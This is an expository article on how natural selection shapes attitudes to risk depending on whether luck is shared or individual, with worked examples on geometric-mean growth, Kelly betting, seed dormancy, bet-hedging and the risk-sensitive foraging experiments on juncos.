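# How natural selection shapes attitudes to risk when luck is shared and when it is individual

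## Shared and individual risk: the basic result

Animals and people often have to choose between a safe option and a gamble. Their attitudes to risk are partly inherited and affect how many descendants they leave, so natural selection acts on these attitudes. Biologists since the 1950s, and later economists, have worked out which attitudes it should produce. Their central result is that this depends on whether luck is shared. Selection favours the behaviour with the highest average number of offspring when each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's. If the whole population has the same luck, selection instead favours the behaviour with the highest geometric mean, a type of average that is lower than the ordinary one whenever outcomes vary.

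Aggregate risk, which some papers call systematic or correlated risk, has the same outcome for everyone exposed to it, as in a drought. Idiosyncratic risk falls on each individual separately, like a hunter's luck on a given day. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare aggregate risk to one coin flip that decides the outcome for everyone, and idiosyncratic risk to a separate flip for each individual. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, gives the example of a population in which every animal has a 5% chance of dying in a given year. If the cause is predators, which each animal meets or escapes independently, about 5% of the population dies each year. If the cause is a very harsh winter, each animal's risk is still 5%, but in any given year either all of them die or none do. Most real risks fall between these extremes.

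### Types, offspring and utility

The basic models greatly simplify biology. Individuals live for one generation, reproduce asexually, and pass on to their offspring an exact copy of their rule for choosing between gambles. All individuals who inherit the same rule make up a type. Offspring are the measure of success because they carry the rule into the next generation. The rule can be as automatic as a reflex, so individuals don't need to understand the gamble or calculate anything.

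Mutation occasionally introduces a new type. Given enough time, the type with the highest long-run growth rate will make up almost the whole population, even if its advantage is slight. A type's long-run growth rate is the average increase per generation in the logarithm of its numbers, measured over many generations. The exponential of that rate is the growth factor, the number by which the type multiplies in a typical generation. No real population can triple every generation for long, but crowding that cuts every type by the same fraction leaves the ratios between them unchanged, and selection acts on those ratios.

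In economics, expected utility is a rule that assigns a number, the utility, to each outcome of a gamble and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if following such a rule. Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same arithmetic mean (the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability). The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that is as good as the gamble.

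Suppose an animal's number of offspring is the square root of the food it gets, so four times the food yields only twice the offspring. The animal can take a sure 4 units of food, which gives it 2 offspring, or a gamble with equal chances of 1 unit or 25, which gives it 1 offspring or 5. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) uses the same offspring numbers.

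### A separate coin for each animal

Take a large type whose members always gamble, and let each member toss its own coin. The expected number of offspring for any one of them is

½ × 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.

Some animals have 5 offspring and some have 1, and the size of the next generation depends only on the total. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws is close to its expected value, which here is 3. The standard deviation of one animal's offspring is 2, so the standard deviation of the average across N animals is 2/√N, or 0.2 for a population of 100 and 0.02 for a population of 10,000. A large population therefore almost exactly triples each generation and grows by a factor of about 3^T over T generations, while a type that always takes the sure food doubles each generation.

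The spread between 1 and 5 offspring doesn't affect the result, and any other independent gamble with an average of 3 offspring would do just as well. So when risk is idiosyncratic, selection favours the type that maximizes expected offspring. As Robson and Robalino point out, this amounts to maximizing expected utility, where the utility function is the function that turns food into offspring. In the example that function is the square root. The gamble's arithmetic mean is 13 units of food, but its certainty equivalent is 9, because 9 units also give 3 offspring. The favoured animal is therefore risk averse about food, but only because each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last.

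### One coin for everyone

Now let a single toss settle the matter for the whole type in each generation. On heads every member has 5 offspring and the population grows fivefold. On tails every member has 1 and the population stays as it was. If H of the first T tosses come up heads, then

N(T) = N(0) × 5^H × 1^(T−H).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives the average growth per generation:

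(1/T) ln [N(T)/N(0)] = (H/T) ln 5 + ((T−H)/T) ln 1.

Over many generations the share of heads, H/T, approaches one half. The growth rate therefore approaches ½ ln 5 + ½ ln 1, or about 0.805. The growth factor approaches the exponential of this average logarithm, √(5 × 1) = √5, or about 2.24, which is the geometric mean of 1 and 5.

Both derivations use the law of large numbers. With separate coins, it averages over the many animals alive at one time, whose offspring add up. With a shared coin, there is one toss per generation, so the averaging can happen only across generations, whose growth factors multiply. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) gives an example where this difference determines whether a population survives. In each generation, the population either doubles or shrinks to a third of its size, with equal probability. The arithmetic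 mean of 2 and ⅓ is 7/6, which suggests steady growth, but the geometric mean is about 0.82, so the population will almost certainly die out.

The table follows three populations of 1,000 animals for ten generations, with a shared coin that happens to land heads five times.

| Generation | Shared coin | Gamble, separate coins | Gamble, one shared coin | Sure food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
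| 1 | heads | 3,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | tails | 9,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | heads | 27,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 | heads | 81,000 | 125,000 | 16,000 |
| 5 | tails | 243,000 | 125,000 | 32,000 |
| 6 | tails | 729,000 | 125,000 | 64,000 |
| 7 | heads | 2,187,000 | 625,000 | 128,000 |
| 8 | heads | 6,561,000 | 3,125,000 | 256,000 |
| 9 | tails | 19,683,000 | 3,125,000 | 512,000 |
| 10 | tails | 59,049,000 | 3,125,000 | 1,024,000 |

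The population with the shared coin is larger than the one with separate coins after the first generation and again after the fourth. By the tenth, it is about one-nineteenth as large.

The two gambling populations have the same expected size. Each toss of the shared coin multiplies the population by 3 on average, and the tosses are independent, so the expected growth over ten generations is 3^10, or 59,049-fold, as it is with separate coins. But with a shared coin, that average depends on rare sequences with many heads. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, only 56 contain eight or more heads, yet they contribute more than three quarters of the expected size. The shared-coin population ends up larger than the separate-coin population in only 17% of sequences, and by generation 100 the chance that it is larger is below one in ten thousand. Levien, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Non-genetic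 variability*, describe the same effect in repeated betting, where the high expected value comes from the unlikely event of winning every time.

They also give an approximation that shows how much variation reduces growth. The average logarithm is roughly the logarithm of the arithmetic mean, minus the variance divided by twice the square of the mean. For 1 or 5 offspring, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4, so the formula gives a growth factor of about 2.40, compared with the true value of 2.24. The estimate is correctly below the mean of 3, but the approximation is more accurate for narrower gambles.

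### When the sharing of luck changes the choice

In the example, the gamble is equivalent to a sure 3 offspring with separate coins and √5, or about 2.24, with a shared one. Both are better than the 2 offspring from a sure 4 units of food. A sure 7 units yields about 2.65 offspring, which is worse than the gamble with separate coins but better than the gamble with a shared one. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 9 units of food with separate coins and 5 with a shared coin. For any sure meal between 5 and 9 units, selection therefore favours gambling when luck is separate and caution when it is shared, even though each animal faces the same odds.

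There are two separate reasons for caution in this example. The gamble offers 13 units of food on average, but diminishing returns reduce its value to 9, and shared luck reduces it further to 5. Okasha stresses that the two effects are distinct, and isolates the second with a case in which the number of offspring is proportional to food. One strategy always yields 5 offspring and another yields either 1 or 9. Their arithmetic means are equal, so neither type gains on the other when luck is independent. When luck is shared, the risky type has a geometric mean of 3 and loses out to the safe type.

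Many gambles involve both kinds of risk. The weather, for example, sets the general level of food, but each animal still has its own good and bad days. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson 2001) gives the rule for such gambles, which is to average the number of offspring over individuals within each state of the environment, take the logarithm of each average, and then average the logarithms over the states.

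Shared risk is most damaging when one of the possible outcomes is zero, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however rare it is. Lacoste and colleagues model genetically identical bacteria that can be in one of two states. Growing cells double when there is no antibiotic and die when there is. Dormant cells neither divide nor die. Suppose the antibiotic arrives at random in one generation out of ten. A population of only growing cells has the highest possible average, 1.8 descendants per cell, but the first dose wipes it out. A population that keeps a fifth of its cells dormant has a lower average, 1.64, but its long-run growth factor is about 1.44 per generation, the highest that any dormant share gives. In this model, the best dormant share is twice the probability of antibiotic, as long as that probability is below one half. Accepting a lower average number of offspring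 in return for less variation between generations is called bet-hedging.

### The parallel with Kelly betting

A gambler who keeps reinvesting faces the same mathematics as the population with the shared coin. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered someone who bets repeatedly at even money, wins each time with probability q, and always stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so its long-run growth rate is q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f). If q is above one half, the growth rate is highest at f = 2q − 1, which means staking a fifth of the bankroll when the chance of winning is 60%. Staking everything would maximize the expected bankroll but would certainly ruin the gambler in the long run. The rule of maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth is now called the Kelly criterion. Kelly noted that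 the logarithm has nothing to do with how the gambler values money, and appears because the logarithms of successive results add up. In the population, individuals correspond to dollars, the state of the environment to the outcome of the bet, and numbers of offspring to the odds. Lacoste and colleagues note that the analogy is limited because a bankroll has an owner who decides how to divide it, while each individual in a population responds on its own. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should maximize the plain average, because his winnings only add up. Offspring multiply because they reproduce in turn, so the plain average is the right guide for a population only when luck splits into a great many independent pieces, as if the gambler had spread the bankroll over thousands of separate bets.

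### Beyond the example

In Robson's (1996) model in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, selection favours a type that is strictly less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to risk that everyone shares. Someone with that type's preferences would sometimes turn down a gamble they would otherwise accept if they learned that the same coin toss decided everyone's outcome, even though their own odds were unchanged. Whether people actually have such preferences is a question for experiments.

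The result can change outside the simple setting of large populations and separate generations. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) found that small simulated populations evolved towards safer strategies than the one that maximizes growth. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) derived the same attitude to both kinds of risk when the environment acts through birth and death rates. The derivation is also not limited to animals. It applies to anything that copies itself or gets copied, passes on its way of choosing, and becomes more or less common depending on how its choices turn out. A lineage, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants or copies taken as one unit on which selection acts, could therefore consist of computer programs, and the same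 question about shared luck would apply to them.

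## How biologists found the cost of shared risk, 1955 to 1990

The geometric mean entered population biology through genetics. In the 1950s biologists were asking what happens to alleles, the competing versions of a gene, when conditions favour one allele in some generations and its rival in others. Dempster (1955) modelled organisms that carry one copy of each gene and all compete in a single population. Each allele in this model is a type, and all of its risk is aggregate because its carriers all leave the same number of offspring in a given generation. Dempster found that selection favours the allele with the highest geometric mean number of offspring across generations. Two years earlier, Levene had studied conditions that vary from place to place within one generation. In *Evolution in a variable environment*, Frank and Slatkin (1990) trace the division between variation in time and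 variation in space, which most later authors kept, to these two papers.

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, which complicates the answer. In *Polymorphism due to selection of varying direction*, Haldane and Jayakar (1963) considered a large, randomly mating population with two alleles, one fully dominant. The other allele affects only individuals with two copies of it, called recessives. If all other individuals have a fitness of 1, both alleles persist as long as the recessives' fitness has an arithmetic mean above 1 and a geometric mean below 1.

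Both averages matter because the two alleles behave differently when they are rare. Let w be the recessives' fitness in some generation. When the recessive allele has a low frequency q, almost all its copies are in individuals that don't show it, and q changes only to about q + q²(w − 1). This means 1/q falls by about w − 1 each generation. The effects of good and bad generations therefore add, and the allele spreads if the arithmetic mean of w is above 1. When the dominant allele is rare, nearly every copy is in an individual of fitness 1 surrounded by recessives of fitness w, so its frequency changes by a factor of about 1/w. These factors multiply over generations, and the dominant allele spreads if the geometric mean of w is below 1. Recessives with a fitness of 1.5 in half of all generations and 0.6 in the other half meet both conditions, since the arithmetic mean is 1.05 and the geometric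 mean is about 0.95.

### Cohen's seeds

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, turned from the fate of alleles to the best way for an organism to behave. Cohen modeled an annual plant whose seeds can germinate or stay dormant in the soil, where some die. He derived the fraction of seeds that should germinate each year to maximize the long-run growth rate, for any probabilities of good and bad yields and any survival rate of dormant seeds.

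Suppose that all dormant seeds survive, and that a germinated seed yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. The two kinds of year are equally likely, and every plant has the same weather. If a fraction g of the seeds germinates, a good year multiplies the stock of seeds by (1 − g) + 10g, or 1 + 9g, and a bad year multiplies it by 1 − g. The long-run growth rate is

½ ln(1 + 9g) + ½ ln(1 − g).

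The growth factor is highest where the product (1 + 9g)(1 − g) = 1 + 8g − 9g² is highest. The product's slope, 8 − 18g, is zero at g = 4/9. With that fraction, a good year multiplies the seeds by 5 and a bad year by 5/9, so the growth factor is √(25/9) = 5/3, or about 1.67 a year.

| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
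| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.50 |
| 4/9 | 5 | 0.56 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.28 |
| 8/9 | 9 | 0.11 | 4.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Full germination has the highest arithmetic mean, but the first bad year wipes the plants out, and the chance of ten years without one is 1 in 1,024. A plant that germinates 8/9 of its seeds does no better in the long run than one whose seeds never germinate. This is the same problem as Kelly's, with each germinated seed as a stake that either returns a profit of nine seeds or is lost. For a bet at those odds with an even chance of winning, the Kelly criterion also gives 4/9.

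The death of dormant seeds has little effect on the best fraction to germinate. If half of them died each year, that fraction would rise only to 9/19, or about 47%, although the growth factor would drop to 1.15. Variation in the yield matters much more. With yields of 9.5 and 0.5 seeds, the average is still 5, but the best fraction is 94%. With yields of 9 and 1, all the seeds should germinate. So the model predicts the most dormancy where good and bad years differ most.

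### Growth on average, extinction in practice

Cohen and Richard Lewontin then studied the more general problem of how any population grows when its growth rate varies at random. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*, showed that the expected size of such a population can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. In one example, a population each year either grows by 10%, with probability 0.9, or shrinks to 30% of its size, with probability 0.1. The arithmetic mean of the growth factor is 1.02, so the expected size rises by 2% a year. The geometric mean is about 0.966, so in the long run a typical population shrinks by more than 3% a year. After a century, the expected size is about seven times the starting size, but a typical population has shrunk to about 3% of its starting size, and about one in five is larger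 than when it started.

The proof works with the logarithm of population size. If each year's growth is independent of the year before, the logarithm after t years is a sum of t independent terms, and its distribution is close to normal. If the yearly terms have mean m and variance s², the logarithm changes by mt on average over t years, with a standard deviation of s√t. When m is negative, the average falls in proportion to t while the spread widens only with √t, so eventually almost the whole distribution lies below the level of a single survivor. The expected population size can still grow because it depends on the upper tail. Under the normal distribution, it changes by a factor of e^((m + s²/2)t), which grows whenever s²/2 is larger than −m.

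Heller and Nehama credit Lewontin and Cohen with the comparison between independent and shared luck that economists later took up.

### Gillespie's two kinds of variance

In 1974 the population geneticist John Gillespie looked at the other source of risk, the separate luck of each individual. Individuals with the same genes meet different conditions as they develop, so they leave different numbers of offspring even within one generation. Gillespie found that this variation also has a cost, but a much smaller one than variation between generations. Okasha gives his two approximations for the fitness of a type, where μ is an individual's mean number of offspring, σ² the variance and N the size of the population:

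- variance within a generation: μ − σ²/N
- variance between generations: μ − σ²/2

The first applies when each individual's luck is independent, and the second when every member of a type does equally well or badly in a given generation. Both assume that fluctuations are small compared with the mean and that offspring numbers are scaled so that the mean is close to 1.

A type whose scaled number of offspring is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability has a variance of 0.04. When luck is independent, this variance lowers the type's effective fitness by 0.0004 in a population of 100 and by 0.000004 in a population of 10,000. When luck is shared, the reduction is 0.02 in a population of any size. A rival that always leaves 0.99 offspring would therefore lose to this type when luck is independent and beat it when luck is shared.

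The second formula follows from the approximation already given for the average logarithm, which comes from a series expansion. For a number of offspring R close to its mean,

ln R ≈ ln μ + (R − μ)/μ − (R − μ)²/(2μ²).

The middle term averages zero and the last averages σ²/(2μ²). Converting back from logarithms gives a geometric mean of about μ − σ²/(2μ), which is Gillespie's formula when μ is 1. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, checks this approximation on a parent that has 3 offspring in one generation and 1 in the next. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the approximation gives 1.75, while the true geometric mean is 1.73.

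Gillespie's 1974 formula for variance within a generation is less securely derived. Shpak (2005), in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, concluded that the formula seems accurate as a rule of thumb but may not follow from Gillespie's argument.

*Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited* traces the term bet-hedging to Montgomery Slatkin's commentary on Gillespie's 1974 model. That origin is a little odd, because the model was about variance within generations, which gives a large population almost nothing to hedge against. Biologists now mostly use the term for variance between generations.

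### When luck is partly shared

Frank and Slatkin brought these models together in 1990. They split the variance in a type's success into the variance of each individual's success and the correlation between individuals. Let ρ be the correlation in number of offspring between two randomly chosen members of a type. The average over n members then has a variance of

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

As n grows the first part vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.1, a type with a million members fluctuates as much as ten independent individuals would. The variance penalty shrinks in the same proportion, so in the long run selection tends to favour the type with the highest value of

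μ − ρσ²/2,

or μ − ρσ²/(2μ) if the mean is not close to 1. Setting ρ to 1 gives Gillespie's cost of variance between generations. His other formula follows from the same expression. In a finite population, two random draws from a type that makes up half of N individuals pick the same individual with probability 2/N. If luck is otherwise independent, ρ is therefore 2/N and the penalty is σ²/N.

The gamble between 1 and 5 offspring has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so the formula gives a growth factor of 3 − ⅔ρ. To check its accuracy, suppose that good and bad seasons are equally likely, and that the gamble succeeds for 75% of the animals in a good season and 25% in a bad one. Each animal's overall odds are still even, but the type averages 4 offspring in good seasons and 2 in bad ones. The variance of that average is 1, a quarter of the individual variance, so ρ is 0.25. The true growth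 factor is √(4 × 2), or about 2.83, which matches the formula to two decimal places. With other percentages, the exact growth factor in this set-up is √(9 − 4ρ). Because the number of offspring is the square root of food, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 9 − 4ρ units of food.

| Correlation ρ | Winners in good and bad seasons | Growth factor by the formula | Exact growth factor | Certainty equivalent in food |
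|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 75%, 25% | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 85%, 15% | 2.67 | 2.65 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 93%, 7% | 2.50 | 2.45 | 6 |
| 1 | 100%, 0% | 2.33 | 2.24 | 5 |

An animal that could have a sure 7 units of food should therefore gamble if ρ is below one half and take the sure food if ρ is higher. The formula's estimate is about 4% too high when luck is fully shared. The simpler version, μ − ρσ²/2, works only after scaling the mean to 1, so it would be badly wrong here, giving a growth factor of 1 for fully shared luck.

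The correlation between members of a type also determines whether hedging is worthwhile. In Frank's example, an animal can get calories in two ways, which return 1.00 and 0.98 on average, each with a variance of 0.1. The two returns are uncorrelated, and the number of offspring is proportional to calories. Putting all its effort into the better behaviour gives a geometric mean of about 0.95. A split of 60% to 40% lowers the average to 0.992 but nearly halves the variance, to 0.052, and raises the geometric mean to 0.966. This helps the type only if its members have their good and bad years together. If their luck is independent and the population is large, each should put all its effort into the better behaviour. In Cohen's model, the plants spread their risk across seeds instead. Seeds with the same genes germinate or wait at random, which lowers the correlation between them.

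Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated a case in which each extra unit of payoff adds more offspring than the last. Variable payoffs then raise an individual's expected number of offspring but can lower the lineage's geometric mean fitness. In their model, a preference for variable payoffs evolved when payoffs were only weakly correlated between individuals.

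Frank warns that the geometric mean principle "misleads as often as it helps". Selection acts on a type's success relative to the population average. A common type makes up much of that average, so when it has a lucky generation the average rises too, and its relative success increases little. A rare type hardly affects the average, so the variance penalty for a type with frequency q is closer to qρσ², which equals ρσ²/2 only when two types are equally common. A rare type can therefore tend to increase even if it has the lower geometric mean. In Dempster's model, the random swings are so large that one allele eventually takes over despite this advantage, and it is more often the one with the higher geometric mean.

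The outcome is different in Levene's setting, where the population lives in many separate patches, each with its own conditions and competition for resources. The swings largely cancel out across patches, so the advantage of being rare can keep both types in the population. Suppose two types have the same mean, and ρσ² within a patch is 0.04 for one and 0.08 for the other. Frank and Slatkin's formula then gives a stable mixture in which two thirds of the population are the less variable type. If the more variable type's mean is higher by 0.02, the stable mixture is half and half.

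### Evidence from deserts and laboratories

Desert annuals are the closest real counterpart to Cohen's plant. Venable (2007), in *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals*, used 22 years of records on 10 species to test the prediction that species with more variable yields have more dormant seeds. Venable measured reproductive success as the proportion of germinated plants that survived to reproduce, multiplied by the number of seeds per survivor. Species whose success varied more from year to year germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds on average. Their success also tended to depend more on growing-season rainfall, a risk that all the plants in an area share. Venable called the result a definitive test, though it is a correlation across only ten species.

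A dormant seed may instead be waiting for a signal that conditions are right, and a plant that can detect such signals has less need to hedge. But the Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* stresses that desert annuals hold back some seeds even in favourable conditions. In experiments on eight Sonoran Desert species, many viable seeds also stayed dormant under every combination of temperature, moisture and season tested, and usually fewer than half germinated. In 12 species from the same desert, observed germination matches the predicted optimum well, but the seeds also respond to conditions that partly predict a good year, so the plants seem to combine imperfect forecasting with hedging.

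It is hard to prove that any trait is a hedge, because a hedge looks like a mistake in most years and its benefit appears only over many generations. Andrew Simons proposed six increasingly convincing categories of evidence, which *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists:

1. a trait that could be a hedge
2. measurements of how much the relevant conditions vary
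3. a genetic basis for the variability of the trait
4. effects of the trait on fitness
5. experiments that show a higher geometric mean in a fluctuating environment
6. a match between the observed amount of hedging and the predicted optimum

The germination fractions of desert annuals provide evidence of the sixth kind. The evidence for animals is weaker. Individual fruit flies differ widely in the light and temperature they prefer, and Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila may reflect an adaptive bet-hedging strategy*, used a model with real weather data to argue that this variation may be a hedge. The later study that lists Simons's categories compared flies from Kenya with flies from Finland, where light and temperature fluctuate more. The two strains differ in how variable their preferences are, even in the laboratory,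 but the researchers claim evidence in only the first three categories and describe the effect on fitness as speculation. Annual killifish live in temporary pools, where eggs that develop at different speeds would be a hedge against unpredictable rain, but *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability in annual killifishes* reports no link between how much development speed varies and how unpredictable the environment is.

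Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch a hedge evolve. In one experiment, 12 bacterial populations lived under conditions that kept favouring new forms. At first, mutation and selection produced one new form after another. But in two of the populations, a strain evolved that switched rapidly and at random between forms, and it persisted.

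## Hungry animals and the energy budget rule, from 1980

Luck that a whole type shares can only favor caution. Around 1980, biologists who studied how animals search for food proposed that the threat of starvation could favor gambling. Under their energy budget rule, an animal should avoid variable food sources if it expects to find enough food to survive, and seek them if it expects to fall short. The rule was the first evolutionary theory of risk attitudes that researchers tested on living animals.

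A small bird might need at least 10 units of food by nightfall to live until morning. On a good day it can choose between a sure 11 units and a gamble with equal chances of 7 or 15. Both average 11, but the bird is certain to survive with the sure food and has only a 50% chance with the gamble. On a bad day the choice is between a sure 9 units and a gamble with equal chances of 5 or 13. Both average 9, but the bird is certain to die with the sure food and has a 50% chance of surviving with the gamble.

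The rule holds even if each bird tosses its own coin, because the chance of survival jumps from 0 to 1 at 10 units. Sharing the luck can even remove the reason to gamble. Suppose some birds have warmer roosts, so that 40% of them survive on 9 units, none on 5 and all on 13. With separate coins, half of the gambling type survive a bad night, compared with 40% of the cautious type. With one coin for the whole type, the gamblers die out on the first bad night that the coin gives them 5 units, so in the long run selection favours caution.

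### Stephens's argument and the z-score model

David Stephens gave the general argument in 1981. Suppose a bird starts the day with reserves x, gains g units an hour on average and has t hours to feed. It expects to reach nightfall with μ = x + gt units, and it needs R. Its daily total is the sum of many small finds, so the total has roughly a normal distribution, with a standard deviation σ that depends on where the bird feeds. The chance that the total exceeds R then depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above R. Winterhalder, Lu and Tucker (1999), in *Risk-Sensitive Adaptive Tactics*, write this as

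Z = (μ − R)/σ.

A higher Z means the bird is more likely to survive. A smaller σ raises Z when μ is above R, but when μ is below R, Z is negative and a larger σ raises it toward zero. The table gives the results for a bird that needs 10 units.

| Expected total μ | Standard deviation σ | Z | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 11 | 4 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.75 | 77% |
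| 9 | 1 | −1 | 16% |
| 9 | 4 | −0.25 | 40% |
| 8 | 4 | −0.5 | 31% |

The model also covers options with different averages. A bird that can count on 11 units with little variation should turn down a more variable option that averages 13, and a bird that expects a steady 9 should accept an average of 8 in exchange for more variation. Even if it gambles, a bird whose mean intake is below R cannot have better than a 50% chance of survival when intake is normally distributed.

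The model assumes that the bird chooses once and keeps to its choice all day. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara showed in 1982 that the rule still holds when the bird can choose again after each find, as long as it compares its needs with what it now expects to have at dusk. Suppose a bird has 8 units, needs 10 by dusk, and can take either a sure unit or an even gamble on 0 or 2. With two choices left, it should take the sure unit both times, but with only one left, it should gamble. Low reserves alone are therefore no reason to take risks. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, criticize later writers who reduced the theory to the idea that need makes animals gamble.

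### The junco experiments

Thomas Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published the first direct test in 1980. They worked with yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, and found that the same birds avoided variable food when they could expect to meet their daily energy needs and preferred it when they could not.

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test on a related species with three levels of food supply. Four birds lived in separate aviaries at 10°C, with ten hours of light a day. A junco in these conditions ate about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight, 163 of them in the first 90 minutes, which left 602 for the rest of the day. Caraco withheld food for one, two or four hours, then fed the bird at 120, 90 or 60 seeds an hour, so it could expect about 900, 585 or 270 more seeds by dark.

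In each experiment, one feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, such as 2, and the other gave either of two equally likely numbers with that average, such as 0 or 4. The bird first made 24 visits on which only one station had food, so that it could learn what each offered, and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more of the 25 free choices for one station as a preference.

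| Food supply | Experiments | Preferred constant food | No preference | Preferred variable food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than needed | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| About enough | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Too little | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The switch is striking, although all 84 experiments come from four birds. It is in the direction the rule predicts, but the rule's reasoning fits the experiments less well. None of the gambles yielded more than twice its average, so even a hungry junco that won every time until dark would have collected at most 540 of the 602 seeds it needed. Gambling could have saved it only if its body reserves covered the rest. The well-fed birds had almost nothing to fear from variable food, because many small independent gambles average out within a day, just as they do across a large population. At 120 seeds an hour, a bird that chose 0 or 8 seeds over a sure 4 would gamble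 about 225 times before dark. Its total would have a standard deviation of about 60 seeds, and its expected 900 would be five standard deviations above its need.

In a later experiment, published in 1990, Caraco and colleagues changed the temperature instead of the food. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a sure 3 seeds and an even gamble on 0 or 6. The researchers calculated that 3 seeds a trial would maintain a bird's weight at 19°C but not at 1°C. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, considers this the clearest demonstration of the effect. The results, as Winterhalder and colleagues report them, are less clear-cut than those from 1981. At 19°C, 61% of the birds avoided risk and one sought it. At 1°C, 42% sought risk and one avoided it, so more than half had no clear preference for the gamble even when they were running short of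 food.

### Support in some species, failure in most studies

Two experiments from 1986 further supported the theory. Stephens and Paton offered rufous hummingbirds two options with the same low average and different variances, and the birds preferred the more variable one. When the researchers added the same amount of food to every reward, which raised the average but left the variances unchanged, the birds switched to the less variable option. An animal that always subtracted a fixed penalty for variance would not switch. Moore and Simm used artificial day length to make five yellow-rumped warblers fatten up as if for migration. These birds chose variable food while gaining weight and went back to constant food once they reached their maximum weight. Five control birds preferred constant food. The threshold can therefore be a weight that a bird needs for a journey, whereas in other theories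 it depends on rivals.

Winterhalder and colleagues found that researchers could regularly make small birds and shrews with high energy needs seek risk, but had trouble doing so with rats, blue jays and several other larger or omnivorous animals. Elephant shrews, which can save energy by going into torpor, also rarely sought risk. This pattern partly fits the theory, because an animal that can survive a bad day has no sharp threshold to meet by nightfall, but it would also mean that the rule seldom applies to large omnivores such as humans.

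Alex Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species in 1996. Most of the studies found that animals respond to variability in food, and the animals that sought it tended to be hungry. But in 2013 Kacelnik and El Mouden found that only 10 of 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets produced the predicted switch, and that failures had become more common over time. The true success rate may be even lower, since successful experiments are easier to publish. Houston and Rosenström conclude that the data do not match the rule, although they consider the older reviews out of date and call for a new one that covers all the experiments.

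Some of the failures may come from the design of the experiments. *Both the past and the present affect risk-sensitive decisions* points out that researchers keep animals short of food for very different lengths of time, and that earlier feeding conditions often affect later choices. An animal may also respond to a laboratory shortage in a way that suited its ancestors' environment, where saving energy was often better than gambling. But these explanations make the rule harder to test, because they can account for almost any failure.

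A more specific problem is how animals respond to wins and losses. A bird that gambles because it expects to fall short of the energy it needs has even more reason to gamble after a loss, so the rule never predicts that it will then switch to the safe option. Yet rats and monkeys often repeat a gamble after winning and abandon it after losing.

### Explanations from perception and learning

Animals may instead respond to variability because of how they perceive and remember food. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference an animal can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Scalar utility theory, which Kacelnik and Brito e Abreu applied to risky choices in 1998, extends this to memory. An animal remembers a reward of size m with a random error whose standard deviation is γm, where γ is a constant, so the standard deviation is twice as large for 6 seeds as for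 3. To choose, the animal recalls one past reward from each option and takes the option whose remembered reward is larger.

Suppose a bird chooses between a sure 5 units of food and an even gamble on 3 or 7, and γ is 0.4, an estimate for starlings. When the bird recalls a 3, the memory is fairly sharp, and the sure option seems larger about 80% of the time. When it recalls a 7, the memory is blurrier, and the sure option still seems larger about 28% of the time. Overall, the bird takes the sure food in 54% of its choices, even though there is no threshold and the preference does not help it survive.

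The theory predicts that the bird will be indifferent between this gamble and a sure reward of √(3 × 7), or about 4.6 units, which is the gamble's geometric mean. This result comes from errors that grow in proportion to the reward, not from population growth, and it holds only when the two outcomes are equally likely. So an experimenter who found that an animal valued an even gamble at its geometric mean could not conclude that its ancestors had faced aggregate risk.

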